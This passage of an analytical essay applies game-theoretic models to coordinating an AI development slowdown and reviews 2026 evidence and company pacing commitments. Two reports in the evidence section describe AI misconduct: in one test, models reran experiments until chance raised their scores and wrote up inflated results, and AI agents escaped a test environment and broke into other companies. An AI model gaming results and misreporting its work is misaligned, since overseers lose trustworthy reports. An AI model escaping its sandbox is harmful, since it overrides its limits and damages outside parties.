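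If the initial risk (p₀) is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero, because people would die during the wait for very little reduction in risk. The best delay is about 8 months if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and 2.6 years if it cuts it by 50 percent. At 90 percent a year, the best delay drops to 1.3 years because the work is finished sooner.

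Bostrom then separates the time before a system capable of superintelligence exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Safety researchers would probably make their fastest progress just after the system appears, when they can test it directly and use it in their own work. In many of the scenarios, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

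Another version adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. It is then better to let the launch date depend on the results than to fix it in advance, launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures. Bostrom notes that such a policy helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

A late pause also works only if developers can still stop when the time comes. In the example where the window has a 10 percent chance of closing each month, a developer that waits two years for the system to exist has an 8 percent chance of finding the window still open. Bostrom's advice therefore works best when companies or governments set up the means to pause long before they need them. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are now at most a few months apart, which leaves little time for any one of them to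 pause alone.

Bostrom warns that pausing too early can also do harm, because people may decide the pause was pointless and be less willing to accept a later one that is needed. This resembles the discouragement that follows a failed attempt in Angeletos and colleagues' model, although here it follows a pause that succeeded but seemed to achieve nothing.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom points out that very long delays can be justified for the sake of future generations if they reduce the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not endorse its narrower perspective all things considered.

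### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Developers can wait for evidence on different questions, and answering some of these questions helps cooperation much more than answering others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common effort. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, a catastrophe cost each member €15.

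Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. In the first, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the second, they knew this but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In the third, a spinning wheel selected the number of chips needed, from 100 to 200, after the students had contributed. The fourth had both kinds of uncertainty.

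| Uncertain | Average number of chips contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of chips needed | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when the students didn't know how many chips the group had to contribute, but not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be did no harm. When the required number was uncertain, the students still pledged about 16 chips each, but 82 percent of them then contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent when nothing was uncertain.

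If the group knows it needs exactly 150 chips and the others provide 135, the last member can prevent a loss of €15 by contributing 15, and every one of those chips is necessary. If the required number is instead equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100, one chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the person who buys it. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after subtracting the €0.05 it pays back. Contributing the full amount is therefore an equilibrium only if 15 divided by the width of the range is at least 0.95, so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide.

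*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this limit in a second experiment, with 500 students and five ranges centered on 150.

| Number of chips needed | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it |
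| 135 to 165 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it, and the others had none |

Better evidence can therefore make no difference for a long time and then suddenly make a large one. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved several. If the range shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of evidence, getting from a width of 100 to 15.8 would take 40 times as much evidence as the group started with. With 25 times as much, the width would be 20 and the groups would still fail. If the response window closed at that point, the research would have come too late to help them cooperate.

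If the result carries over to AI, research on where the danger begins and how much restraint would avoid it should help cooperation more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be. But the experiments differ from a global game because all the students had the same information about the threshold. They also played for small stakes, contributed only once and could not respond to one another's contributions.

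*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that experiments have found more cooperation with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. But Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early warning signals tend to arrive when there may be little time left to act. They recommend giving countries other reasons to cooperate, such as the trade restrictions on outsiders in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Such restrictions can turn the problem back into a coordination game even without better evidence about the threshold.

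### A response window that shrinks during a pause

Once a slowdown has begun, its members need a different kind of evidence, about whether the others are complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long they have to detect a breach and respond. In Gan's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Initially, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still.

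The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but computing power doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumes research later has more computing power and advances faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it resumed after 12 months of the pause, and in 5.7 months if it resumed after 24. If it broke the agreement in month 12 and the leader found out ten months later, the follower would already be ahead. If it had broken the agreement at the start of the pause, the leader would have found out before the follower caught up, even with the same ten-month delay.

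Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within this window. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without being answered in time, and 1 if both race. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the window lasts w months, it misses a secret advance with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most about 0.056. Together, the two limits require a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on, monitoring good enough to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

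The 18.9 months depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
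| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

At half the monitoring cost, the agreement can hold at any time up to month 31.8. After that, the pause is due to end before a secret advance could succeed, so the calculation no longer applies. Equal rivals have less time because a follower that relies on its own research can catch up in 4.4 months. This matters for AI companies, whose leads are often short.

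Even in the months when the agreement can hold, the minimum level of monitoring would miss a secret advance 68 percent of the time, because it only has to make cheating unprofitable on average. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, far more than either country would pay for in this example. It also remains an equilibrium throughout for both countries to race, so the agreement still depends on each expecting the other to comply.

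In another variant, the agreement cannot sustain itself at first. The main example assumes that a race between the two countries carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 80 percent in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model. At that level, a leader that discovered a secret advance would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring prevents cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The threat can then sustain the agreement until month 10.4, but something else would have to sustain it for the first 6.1 months.

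A lower risk does not solve the problem. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of the scenario's 75 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less. The agreement can then hold only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

These dates all rest on scenario assumptions, not measurements. The 18-month takeoff at full speed, the 75 percent risk, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the countries' payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations and states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although the leader in the simulation still finishes first after restarting on schedule. The finding that the window shrinks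 is more reliable than the dates, because it holds in every version Gan tests that has a window at all. A long pause would therefore need faster detection in its second year than in its first, or a limit on the growth of computing power.

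## How the timing of disclosure changes the outcome

A government or outside evaluator may be able to help developers coordinate by choosing what to publish and when, without changing anyone's payoffs. Economists call this information design. Designers often plan for the worst case. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026), for example, assumes that if several equilibria exist, players end up in the one with the fewest cooperators.

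Much of this research studies how to protect something that already exists, such as a bank or a currency peg, from people who might abandon it. The closest parallel for AI is keeping a slowdown going, and only some of the results also help to start one.

### Asking developers in groups

In *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, Basak and Zhou (2020) study a very large number of players who decide in a fixed order whether to attack a regime. Each player has a private signal of the regime's strength and cannot see earlier decisions. Before play begins, the regime's defender commits to a schedule of public tests. Each test shows only whether the regime would survive if nobody else attacked.

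This model also applies to starting a slowdown, if the regime is the proposed slowdown and attacking means refusing to join. A government asks one group of developers at a time to join. Before each group decides, the government announces whether the slowdown can still reach the share of developers it needs. As in the one-period game, a developer joins if it thinks the probability of success is above c. Zhou and Basak (2015) described an earlier version of *Diffusing Coordination Risk* similarly, with a planner who approaches agents in turn to get them to cooperate.

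Suppose the last group contains 5 percent of developers and hears that success is still possible. Their refusals can ruin the slowdown only if it has less than 5 percentage points to spare. If private errors are large compared with the group, even a developer at the switching point thinks such a narrow margin is unlikely, so the whole group joins. The group before it can count on the last group, so it joins too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first group. With enough groups, the only equilibrium in signal cutoffs is one where everyone joins whenever success is possible. Basak and Zhou leave open whether other kinds of equilibria exist.

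In their numerical example, c is 0.7 and the private errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If everyone decides without any announcement, the slowdown holds only if it needs at most 30 percent of developers to take part. With two groups there are five equilibria, and in the worst of them the limit is 34 percent. By their formula, five groups are enough to leave only the best equilibrium, in which the slowdown holds even if it needs every developer.

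Better private evidence makes this harder. If the errors were half as large, it would take nine groups, and there are too few frontier developers to form that many. The theorem also assumes that each developer is too small to affect the outcome on its own. In a small industry, it may work better to let companies decide openly, one after another, as in Gale's chain of responses. Basak and Zhou point out that two large currency speculators who moved this way would both attack the peg, which is why its defender might prefer to reveal less. Similarly, two developers who moved this way would both slow, as long as neither gains more by racing while the other slows.

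The result for small players requires private evidence. If all developers have the same evidence, and it shows that a slowdown needs at least some volunteers, universal refusal remains an equilibrium no matter how often the government makes announcements. AI developers probably agree that a slowdown needs some volunteers, unless a law or a chip shortage might slow everyone anyway. The government also needs the authority to set each group's decision date, because developers that could choose their own dates might all wait to go last.

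A government needs little commitment to announce honestly whether a slowdown can still succeed. If it cares only about success, it gains nothing by hiding that success has become impossible. It might lie if it also valued each developer's restraint in a slowdown that fails. Developers must also believe that the announcements will continue, since each group joins partly because it expects later groups to hear that success is still possible.

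### An alarm worth waiting for

*Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) presents a second model, in which players choose when to act. If we apply it to a slowdown already in force, the irreversible action is leaving the slowdown. A developer that leaves immediately gets a payoff of 1. One that stays gets 2 if the slowdown lasts and 0 if it collapses. One that leaves late, once collapse is unavoidable, gets 1 − k, where k is the loss from delaying.

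Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to stay in a slowdown or leave. There is a 10 percent chance that the slowdown will fail whatever they do, a 10 percent chance that it will last whatever they do, and an 80 percent chance that it will last only if both stay. A developer that expects the other to leave gets 1 by leaving and only 0.2 on average by staying, so both leaving is an equilibrium. It remains one even if an evaluator announces at the start that the slowdown can last, because each developer may still expect the other to leave.

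Now suppose the evaluator promises to sound an alarm on a set date if, and only if, the slowdown can no longer last, whether because of outside circumstances or because someone has left. The argument has three steps:

1. A developer that waits for this date must plan to leave if the alarm sounds and stay if it does not. If it intended to leave either way, it would do better to leave immediately.
2. If there is no alarm, everyone who waited therefore stays, and the slowdown lasts.
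3. Even if the other developer leaves immediately, waiting is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (1 − k). This is more than 1 if k is below about 0.11.

If each week of waiting lowers a developer's payoff by 0.02, the alarm date must be at most about five and a half weeks away. Both developers then wait, and they learn from silence that the slowdown can last and that neither has left. This reasoning rules out every other outcome, so the result doesn't depend on the developers trusting each other.

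The alarm also helps in a global game with many players. Suppose the payoffs are the same, except that leaving after a collapse is worth nothing. Without an alarm, the slowdown survives only if it can withstand losing more than half of its members. With an alarm and a 5 percent chance that the slowdown becomes vulnerable to collapse before the alarm date, it survives if it can withstand losing more than about 5 percent of its members. If that chance is 20 percent, the threshold rises to 17 percent.

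The alarm must depend on departures as well as outside evidence. If it depended only on a measure of AI capability, it might not go off even after so many developers had left that the slowdown was certain to fail. Developers would then have less reason to wait for the alarm.

Basak and Zhou state that this kind of alarm cannot persuade players to take an irreversible action, such as investing. It therefore cannot start a slowdown if slowing is the irreversible step, because developers would keep racing while they waited for the announcement. The result applies better if the irreversible step is a commitment to race, such as a very large training run. An evaluator could ask developers to hold off for a few weeks and promise to announce if a joint slowdown had become impossible. The waiting periods proposed in 2026 could provide that time.

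The alarm may also work less well if developers can leave the slowdown and rejoin it later. Each might leave immediately, planning to return if there was no alarm. If enough of them did this, their departures would set off the alarm and end a slowdown that could have lasted.

### Silence while participation is on target

*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) analyzes a designer who publishes nothing as long as enough players take the action the designer prefers. The name comes from put options, which insure investors against a fall in price. The model has very many small players, who all have the same information and see how many others are taking each action. Each player can switch actions only at random times.

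If the evaluator prefers slowing, it sets a participation target that rises as fast as developers' opportunities to change course allow. If participation falls too far below the target, the evaluator publishes evidence that will very probably make developers slightly more confident that slowing is right, but has a small chance of making them much less confident.

Suppose slowing is best, whatever others do, once developers think the danger is at least 62 percent likely to be serious. They currently think it is 61 percent likely. The evaluator has a test with a 91 percent chance of raising their belief to 62 percent and a 9 percent chance of lowering it to 51 percent. Each developer knows that if many others race, the evaluator will publish the test, and most likely every developer able to change course will then slow. A developer that races now may be unable to change its own action for some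 time, so it prefers to slow now.

If the belief is 60 percent, a similar test would probably raise it to 61 percent, where developers slow for the reason just given, so they slow at 60 percent too. Koh and colleagues show that a well-chosen series of tests extends this argument down to the belief at which slowing would not be worthwhile even if everyone else joined as soon as possible. Above that level, in the only equilibrium, everyone slows at the first opportunity. The evaluator never has to publish a test, and developers learn nothing new about the danger from its silence.

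The evaluator doesn't need to bind itself to this policy in advance. If participation fell short, it would want to publish, because even a bad result would leave developers confident enough for the same policy to work again. But if a test could rule out the danger completely, the evaluator might break its promise to publish, because one such result would end the slowdown for good.

Koh and colleagues find that if developers are already too pessimistic to consider slowing worthwhile, the evaluator should publish precise evidence immediately. Delay makes a slowdown harder to achieve because more developers switch to racing in the meantime.

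Unlike the alarm, this policy can help start a slowdown. It works from any initial level of participation, including none, and a variant covers games where players cannot undo the preferred action. But it depends on developers being unable to change course all at once. If they could, they might return to racing together before the evaluator could respond.

The small number of developers is a more serious problem. With finitely many players, the gap between the worst and best outcomes shrinks at least as fast as the ninth root of their number grows. Under this bound, halving the gap could take 512 times as many players, so the theorem guarantees very little for five companies. Real evaluators may also be unable to design tests with such finely adjusted odds, and a public body might reasonably refuse to give up conclusive tests.

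### Calendars, alarms and continuous publication

An evaluator of AI acceleration could publish on fixed dates, sound an alarm when an indicator passes a set threshold, or publish all its evidence as it arrives. No model compares these policies directly, but the results above suggest what each would do well.

A fixed review calendar gives developers shared dates on which to act. It can also lead them to postpone an irreversible commitment to race if the next review is close. But developers considering a slowdown have the same reason to wait, so they keep racing until the review. Suppose the response window has a 10 percent chance of closing each month, and important evidence appears at a random time between reviews. The chance that the window closes before the next review is about 5 percent with monthly reviews, 14 percent with quarterly reviews and 43 percent with annual ones.

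An alarm that sounds at a set threshold avoids this wait. It resembles a one-time stress test, which a bank passes only if its strength exceeds a set level. Basak and Zhou (2020) explain that if the level is high enough, nobody abandons a bank that passes, but some sound banks fail. An alarm that sounds only when the evidence for slowing is very strong may likewise get all developers to slow down, but it would not sound in weaker cases where a slowdown would still be worthwhile. The evaluator would also be tempted to sound it when the evidence was just short of the threshold. Developers would therefore need a way to check the evidence, or a reason to believe the evaluator would keep to its rule.

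Continuous publication loses no time, but shared evidence can leave several equilibria, and gradual news may never change what developers expect of one another. In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz (2019) find that a large common shock can change what most players do even before conditions reach the critical threshold. This happens only if very large shocks are fairly common, because such shocks make players less sure how their own payoffs compare with others'. Their shocks are changes in conditions, not in how someone publishes news, so the result only indirectly supports saving evidence for one large announcement. Holding evidence back also uses up the response window.

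A calendar of reviews and an alarm partly offset each other's weaknesses. An evaluator could hold frequent reviews that report both the evidence and the level of participation, and sound an alarm between reviews only for large changes. It could also promise extra tests if participation fell below a target, as in *Informational Puts*.

### Late alarms, false alarms and missing evidence

An alarm set too late can fail because developers may leave before its date. In the example with two developers, an alarm ten weeks away raises the penalty for leaving late to 0.2. A developer that expects the other to leave then gets only 0.92 from waiting, so both leaving immediately is an equilibrium again. Basak and Zhou cite anecdotal evidence that bank stress tests worked better in the United States than in Europe, where they arguably came too late. US regulators announced the procedures for their first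 such test in February 2009 and published the results that May.

A false alarm can cause the slowdown to collapse, because everyone who waited then leaves. Missed alarms do less damage if they are rare. In the example, if the alarm comes early enough for k to be 0.05, waiting is still best whatever the other developer does, as long as the alarm misses at most about 6 percent of the cases in which the slowdown can no longer last. An evaluator therefore cannot prevent false alarms by sounding the alarm only when it is certain, because it would miss too many real failures.

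Developers must also believe that the evaluator wants to tell the truth. An evaluator that cares only about whether the slowdown lasts has no reason to hide that the slowdown can no longer be saved. But one that wants to delay the return to racing for as long as possible would stay silent, since an alarm makes everyone leave at once. If developers suspect this, silence no longer reassures them. *Informational Puts* has a similar weakness, because its policy can work without commitment only if developers believe the evaluator's statements are informative.

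The hardest assumption to meet may be that the evaluator has the necessary evidence. In the alarm model, the principal observes the true state of the regime and every departure, even when players have private information. An AI evaluator would have to learn much of this from the developers, and they might conceal a restarted training run or a sudden improvement in their research agents.

In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study one party that holds evidence and chooses what to disclose to another, which then offers terms. They find that any payoffs information design could achieve are also possible in an equilibrium with voluntary disclosure. This offers some encouragement, but they do not study a coordination game among rivals. A developer may exaggerate the danger to make its competitors slow down, or hide it to avoid restrictions on its own work. Inspectors inside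 the companies could reduce both problems, but if they passed everything on to all developers, the rapid pooling of evidence could keep the race going.

Developers will also keep learning after each announcement. Basak and Zhou show that an evaluator can handle new outside evidence by scheduling another alarm soon after it arrives, provided there is enough time before more evidence arrives. This might work for evidence from major model releases, which come months apart. It would be much harder if the important evidence came from experiments that each company ran daily.

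## Evidence of acceleration and attempts to slow, 2023 to 2026

Before 2026, most of the evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development stayed inside the companies that produced it. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators published some of it, and the heads of rival companies began to call for a slower pace. The record is short and has gaps, but it includes enough dates and numbers to compare with the game-theoretic models.

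### The evidence and its origins

The first large release of internal data was Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, on June 4, 2026. In it, Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The company said it had not reached that point, but that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026) that, in records of real research projects, the share of cases in which Anthropic's models chose a better next step than people did had risen to 64 percent.

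Code output is a poor measure of research speed. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work cannot go faster, even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research and notes that colleagues disagree with the result. Staff surveys are not much better. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

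In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report was more hesitant. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

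METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

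People who looked only at released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Outside tests have had mixed results. In October, the research group Epoch AI tested whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. The method from Anthropic's Fable 5 brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until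 chance improved their scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A company that relied on such write-ups would overestimate its own acceleration.

A METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found a larger effect on a narrower task. Participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two results are compatible because making a given script faster is a very different task from inventing a new method.

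Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

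Both statements could be true. If progress is getting harder, AI may be contributing a lot but only keeping the pace steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using a broader definition of self-improvement, or Google DeepMind may have seen new evidence in the weeks between the two statements. Its rivals cannot tell which explanation is correct.

| Published in 2026 | Finding | Origin of the evidence |
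|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic's engineers ship 8 times as much code | Internal |
| August | Anthropic's research speed-up is below 2 | Internal, with a less certain private version |
| October | No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind | Internal |
| October | One model achieves 15% of a human method's gain and another achieves none | Outside test |
| November 5 | Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before | Internal, with most of the key evidence redacted |
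| November 29 | Self-improvement is a major factor in Google DeepMind's gains | Internal, described in an interview |
| November 30 | Newer model makes people 1.8 times as fast on one task | Outside experiment |

### Precision, delay and comparability

METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, shows progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this increase. But Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

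More data of the same kind would not settle which analysis is right. But in the models, a developer that waits long enough learns the truth, because each new signal has an independent error. Real tests also become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Developers may therefore know their own systems' capabilities less precisely as the acceleration continues.

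The evidence also arrives late. On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic might have crossed its warning threshold, but that view concerned models from July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. If the response window has a 10 percent chance of closing each month, as in the earlier example, it has about a one in three chance of closing during such a delay. Anthropic had the underlying data much sooner, so the delay mainly affected its rivals and the public.

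Comparing companies is harder still because they report different measures. Anthropic reports how much of its code AI writes, while Google DeepMind reports how many code changes need a person. AI could write 80 percent of the code at a company where people steer 88 percent of the changes, so the two figures do not show which company is further along. Each company also uses its own capability index. METR has published no comparable inside assessment of acceleration at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and one company's rate of improvement is weak evidence of how fast the others are improving.

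METR's conclusion is a public signal, which AP (2026) reported the same day, but most of the evidence behind it remains private. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* studies this conflict, in which proof of a hazard also helps competitors. Rivals therefore know METR's conclusion but have to guess how much weight it deserves.

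These findings concern whether AI is accelerating, how much and why, but they don't measure θ, the share of developers that must slow for a slowdown to hold. A company could be certain that the pace of progress had doubled and still not know whether a slowdown needed three companies or every capable developer in the United States and China. In the main model, developers need better evidence about θ to end a quiet phase, so better measurements of acceleration would not necessarily end one.

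### From the 2023 letter to the September statements

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it and founded the AI company xAI the same year. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did not sign, and no leading developer announced a pause.

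Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Their scheme is close to an alarm with a set threshold, but the trigger is a failed test rather than evidence of acceleration.

Leading developers began to publicly discuss a slowdown in 2026. In its June warning, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier AI development. It added that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was no chance of a slowdown, partly because Musk would never agree to one.

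The next month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. The pause followed a security failure at one company and did not depend on rivals pausing too.

A week after that disclosure, the statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 signatures and noted that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company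 to slow down, so signing it did not commit anyone to losing revenue or position.

On September 12, four leaders of rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote an hour later that Amodei was right, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their statements were otherwise only a bid to shape regulation in their own favor.

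Amodei's essay set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Hosting evaluators would help outsiders verify a slowdown, but it does not itself slow development.

### Reactions in China and Washington

The September statements did not lead to a similar movement in China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar's feature, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger, so Guo may have been objecting to the rivalry in the proposal as much as to slowing down. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China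 and he wanted to keep it that way.

Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how long companies in democratic countries can slow by themselves. In the main model, Chinese developers may be part of the share that must join. If so, even a firm agreement among the four American companies would not be enough. The American and Chinese governments have had some contact, and Amodei later welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

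The AI Futures Project wants a pause much sooner than Amodei does. In August, its *How to pace the US frontier* argued that it may be good to begin with American rules and extend them to other countries later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and China seems determined to race, Lifland recommends that American developers resume as slowly as they can without losing their lead.

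The two sides disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. An early pause would then act as a visible first move in Gale's chain of responses, but it would work only if the Chinese government saw it as an invitation to join rather than a chance to catch up.

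### The first company commitments

Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still rejected a full pause. One proposed law would require a company to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment, covering each new model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

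In a different proposal the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A shared measure would make the companies' evidence easier to compare, but only if they could agree on one that was hard to manipulate.

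Two groups have estimated how much time the waiting periods and the training delay would gain. Lifland estimates how much they would delay the full automation of AI research and then of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much they would delay superintelligence.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
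|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although this is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, but researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If dangerous capabilities were six model generations away, 14-day waits would postpone them by less than 84 days unless all research stopped during each wait.

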